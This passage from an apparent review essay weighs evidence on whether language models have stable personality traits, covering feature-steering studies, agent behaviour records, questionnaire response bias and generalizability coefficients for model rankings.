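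The line may partly represent vocabulary. The models in PersonaLLM copied trait words from their prompts, and a prompt that encourages extraversion could similarly fill the answers with words about parties. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, raised this objection to such methods and tried to rule it out in their own. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, with one reaction in each pair showing a high level of a trait and the other a low level. They then looked for single features of a model's internal activity that were active mostly for one level.

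The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high-conscientiousness reactions and 31 of the low-conscientiousness ones. Rewriting the texts in different words changed these counts to 349 and 20, so the feature probably doesn't depend on particular words. For neuroticism, rewriting changed the counts from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101, which suggests that wording contributed to the original result. Strengthening or weakening the chosen features shifted the model's responses to new situations in either direction.

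This is better evidence of validity than steadiness is, because it connects the internal measure to what the model does. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Their result also shows that the model can express a trait, but not how much of it the model expresses by default. To validate a default score, researchers could calculate it for many models and check whether it predicts how people rate those models' ordinary texts. They would need access to the models' internal activity, which companies don't provide for most leading models.

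### The case for stable traits

Researchers can interpret this evidence to mean that models have stable traits, that models only show whatever traits the prompt suggests, or that traits belong to a model in a specified setting.

The best recent evidence for stable traits comes from models doing ordinary tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of such tasks and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They used LIWC-22 to count words and a second set of features to describe the models' actions. They then subtracted the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software through which a model acts.

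A feature counted as trait-like only if it was repeatable within a task, differences between models correlated at least .3 on average from one task to another, and at least 10% of the remaining variation lay between models. Of 318 features, 79 met all three criteria. They formed six groups, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were the least energetic.

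Differences between models that persist across such varied work are hard to attribute to one prompt. But three quarters of the features failed the stability test, and a feature could pass even if 90% of the variation left after subtracting each task's average effect was within models. That subtraction doesn't remove interactions between model and task, so a model could still be unusually talkative in research and ordinary in programming. The stable tendencies were also not the ones that questionnaires measure. The correlation between the energetic score and self-reported extraversion was .07.

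*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the tested models kept their relative level of caution when making choices in navigation, medical triage and finance. A stable attitude to risk makes stable traits more plausible, but it may not show in a model's writing.

### The case for role-play

The opposite view is that a model has no personality until a prompt suggests one. This explains why the ADHD scores depended mostly on the persona and why GPT-4o-mini scored higher on neuroticism after an imaginary divorce. The weak questionnaire evidence for stable traits also supports this view.

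Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Some items indicate a high level of a trait ("I worry about things") and others a low level ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who simply favours one end of the scale gives the same answer to both. Across respondents, real trait differences make the average answers to the two kinds of item correlate negatively, and response bias makes them correlate positively. If ρ is that correlation, then

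share due to response bias = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and .68 among the models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Ten commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had weaker biases than the open ones, but their answers still didn't follow the human pattern.

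This result removes much of the evidence for stable traits that questionnaires seemed to provide. It doesn't show that models have no stable traits, as Meyer and colleagues caution, because the questions may suit people better than models. The biases they found were fairly stable within each model, but they affected only how the model used the questionnaire's scale, so they would not appear in an essay.

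A persona's influence on the answers probably also depends on what it describes. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) presents a way to calculate how much each part of a prompt, including the persona, contributes to the variation in a model's answers to a questionnaire item. One of its personas is a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who enjoys yoga and street photography. That description gives a model little guidance on many items, so it may have less influence than the ADHD personas, which described the same characteristics that their questionnaire measured.

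Different models write differently even when they receive the same prompt, which contradicts the strong version of this view. Llama and Claude differed on the same Reddit posts, and the models that Zhao and colleagues studied differed across many tasks. A defender could reply that the helpful assistant is also a role, and that each company trains its models to play a different version of it. That is plausible, but a role that training has built into a model is a lasting property of that model, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call it a trait.

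### The case for traits in a setting

The third view is that models differ, but that each difference depends on the conditions under which it was measured. The main evidence for this is the interactions between model and prompt. Claude expressed a moderate ADHD persona much more weakly than GPT-5.1, and the rankings that Trhlik and colleagues found changed with the kind of text. Rankings in the video blog were the most unusual, with an average correlation of only .36 with those in the other four contexts, compared with at least .57 for each of the others. Even the neutral prompt was a specific context, with results close to those for news articles.

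One objection is that this view could excuse any inconsistency, since a researcher can always blame a different setting. Generalizability theory offers an answer, because it estimates how well a ranking from one set of prompts would hold for similar prompts:

coefficient = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of prompts)

A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would stay the same. For agreeableness, the shares that Trhlik and colleagues report correspond to a model variance of about 1.44 and an interaction variance of about 0.91, after adjusting for having only nine models and five contexts. With a single context, the coefficient is 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.91) = 0.61. With the average of all five, it is 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.91 ÷ 5) = 0.89. For the other four traits, the coefficient is 0.66 to 0.70 with one context and slightly over 0.9 with five.

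One kind of text is therefore a weak basis for ranking models, but five kinds would be reasonable if other settings resemble those tested. Even a reliable ranking can reflect differences too small to matter, as it did here. A useful claim about a model's trait needs both a reliability coefficient and the size of the difference between models, in points or standard deviations.

The evidence fits this view best, though it allows for some broad tendencies that persist across many settings. Text from the newest models could change this assessment. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the most recent models that Zhao and colleagues name in their main findings, already have successors. The study also used mostly practical tasks, which give a model less opportunity to sound warm or anxious than a letter or a story would. A stronger test would have current models write several kinds of text on many topics, with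 repeated runs and no persona, and have human readers check the trait scores.
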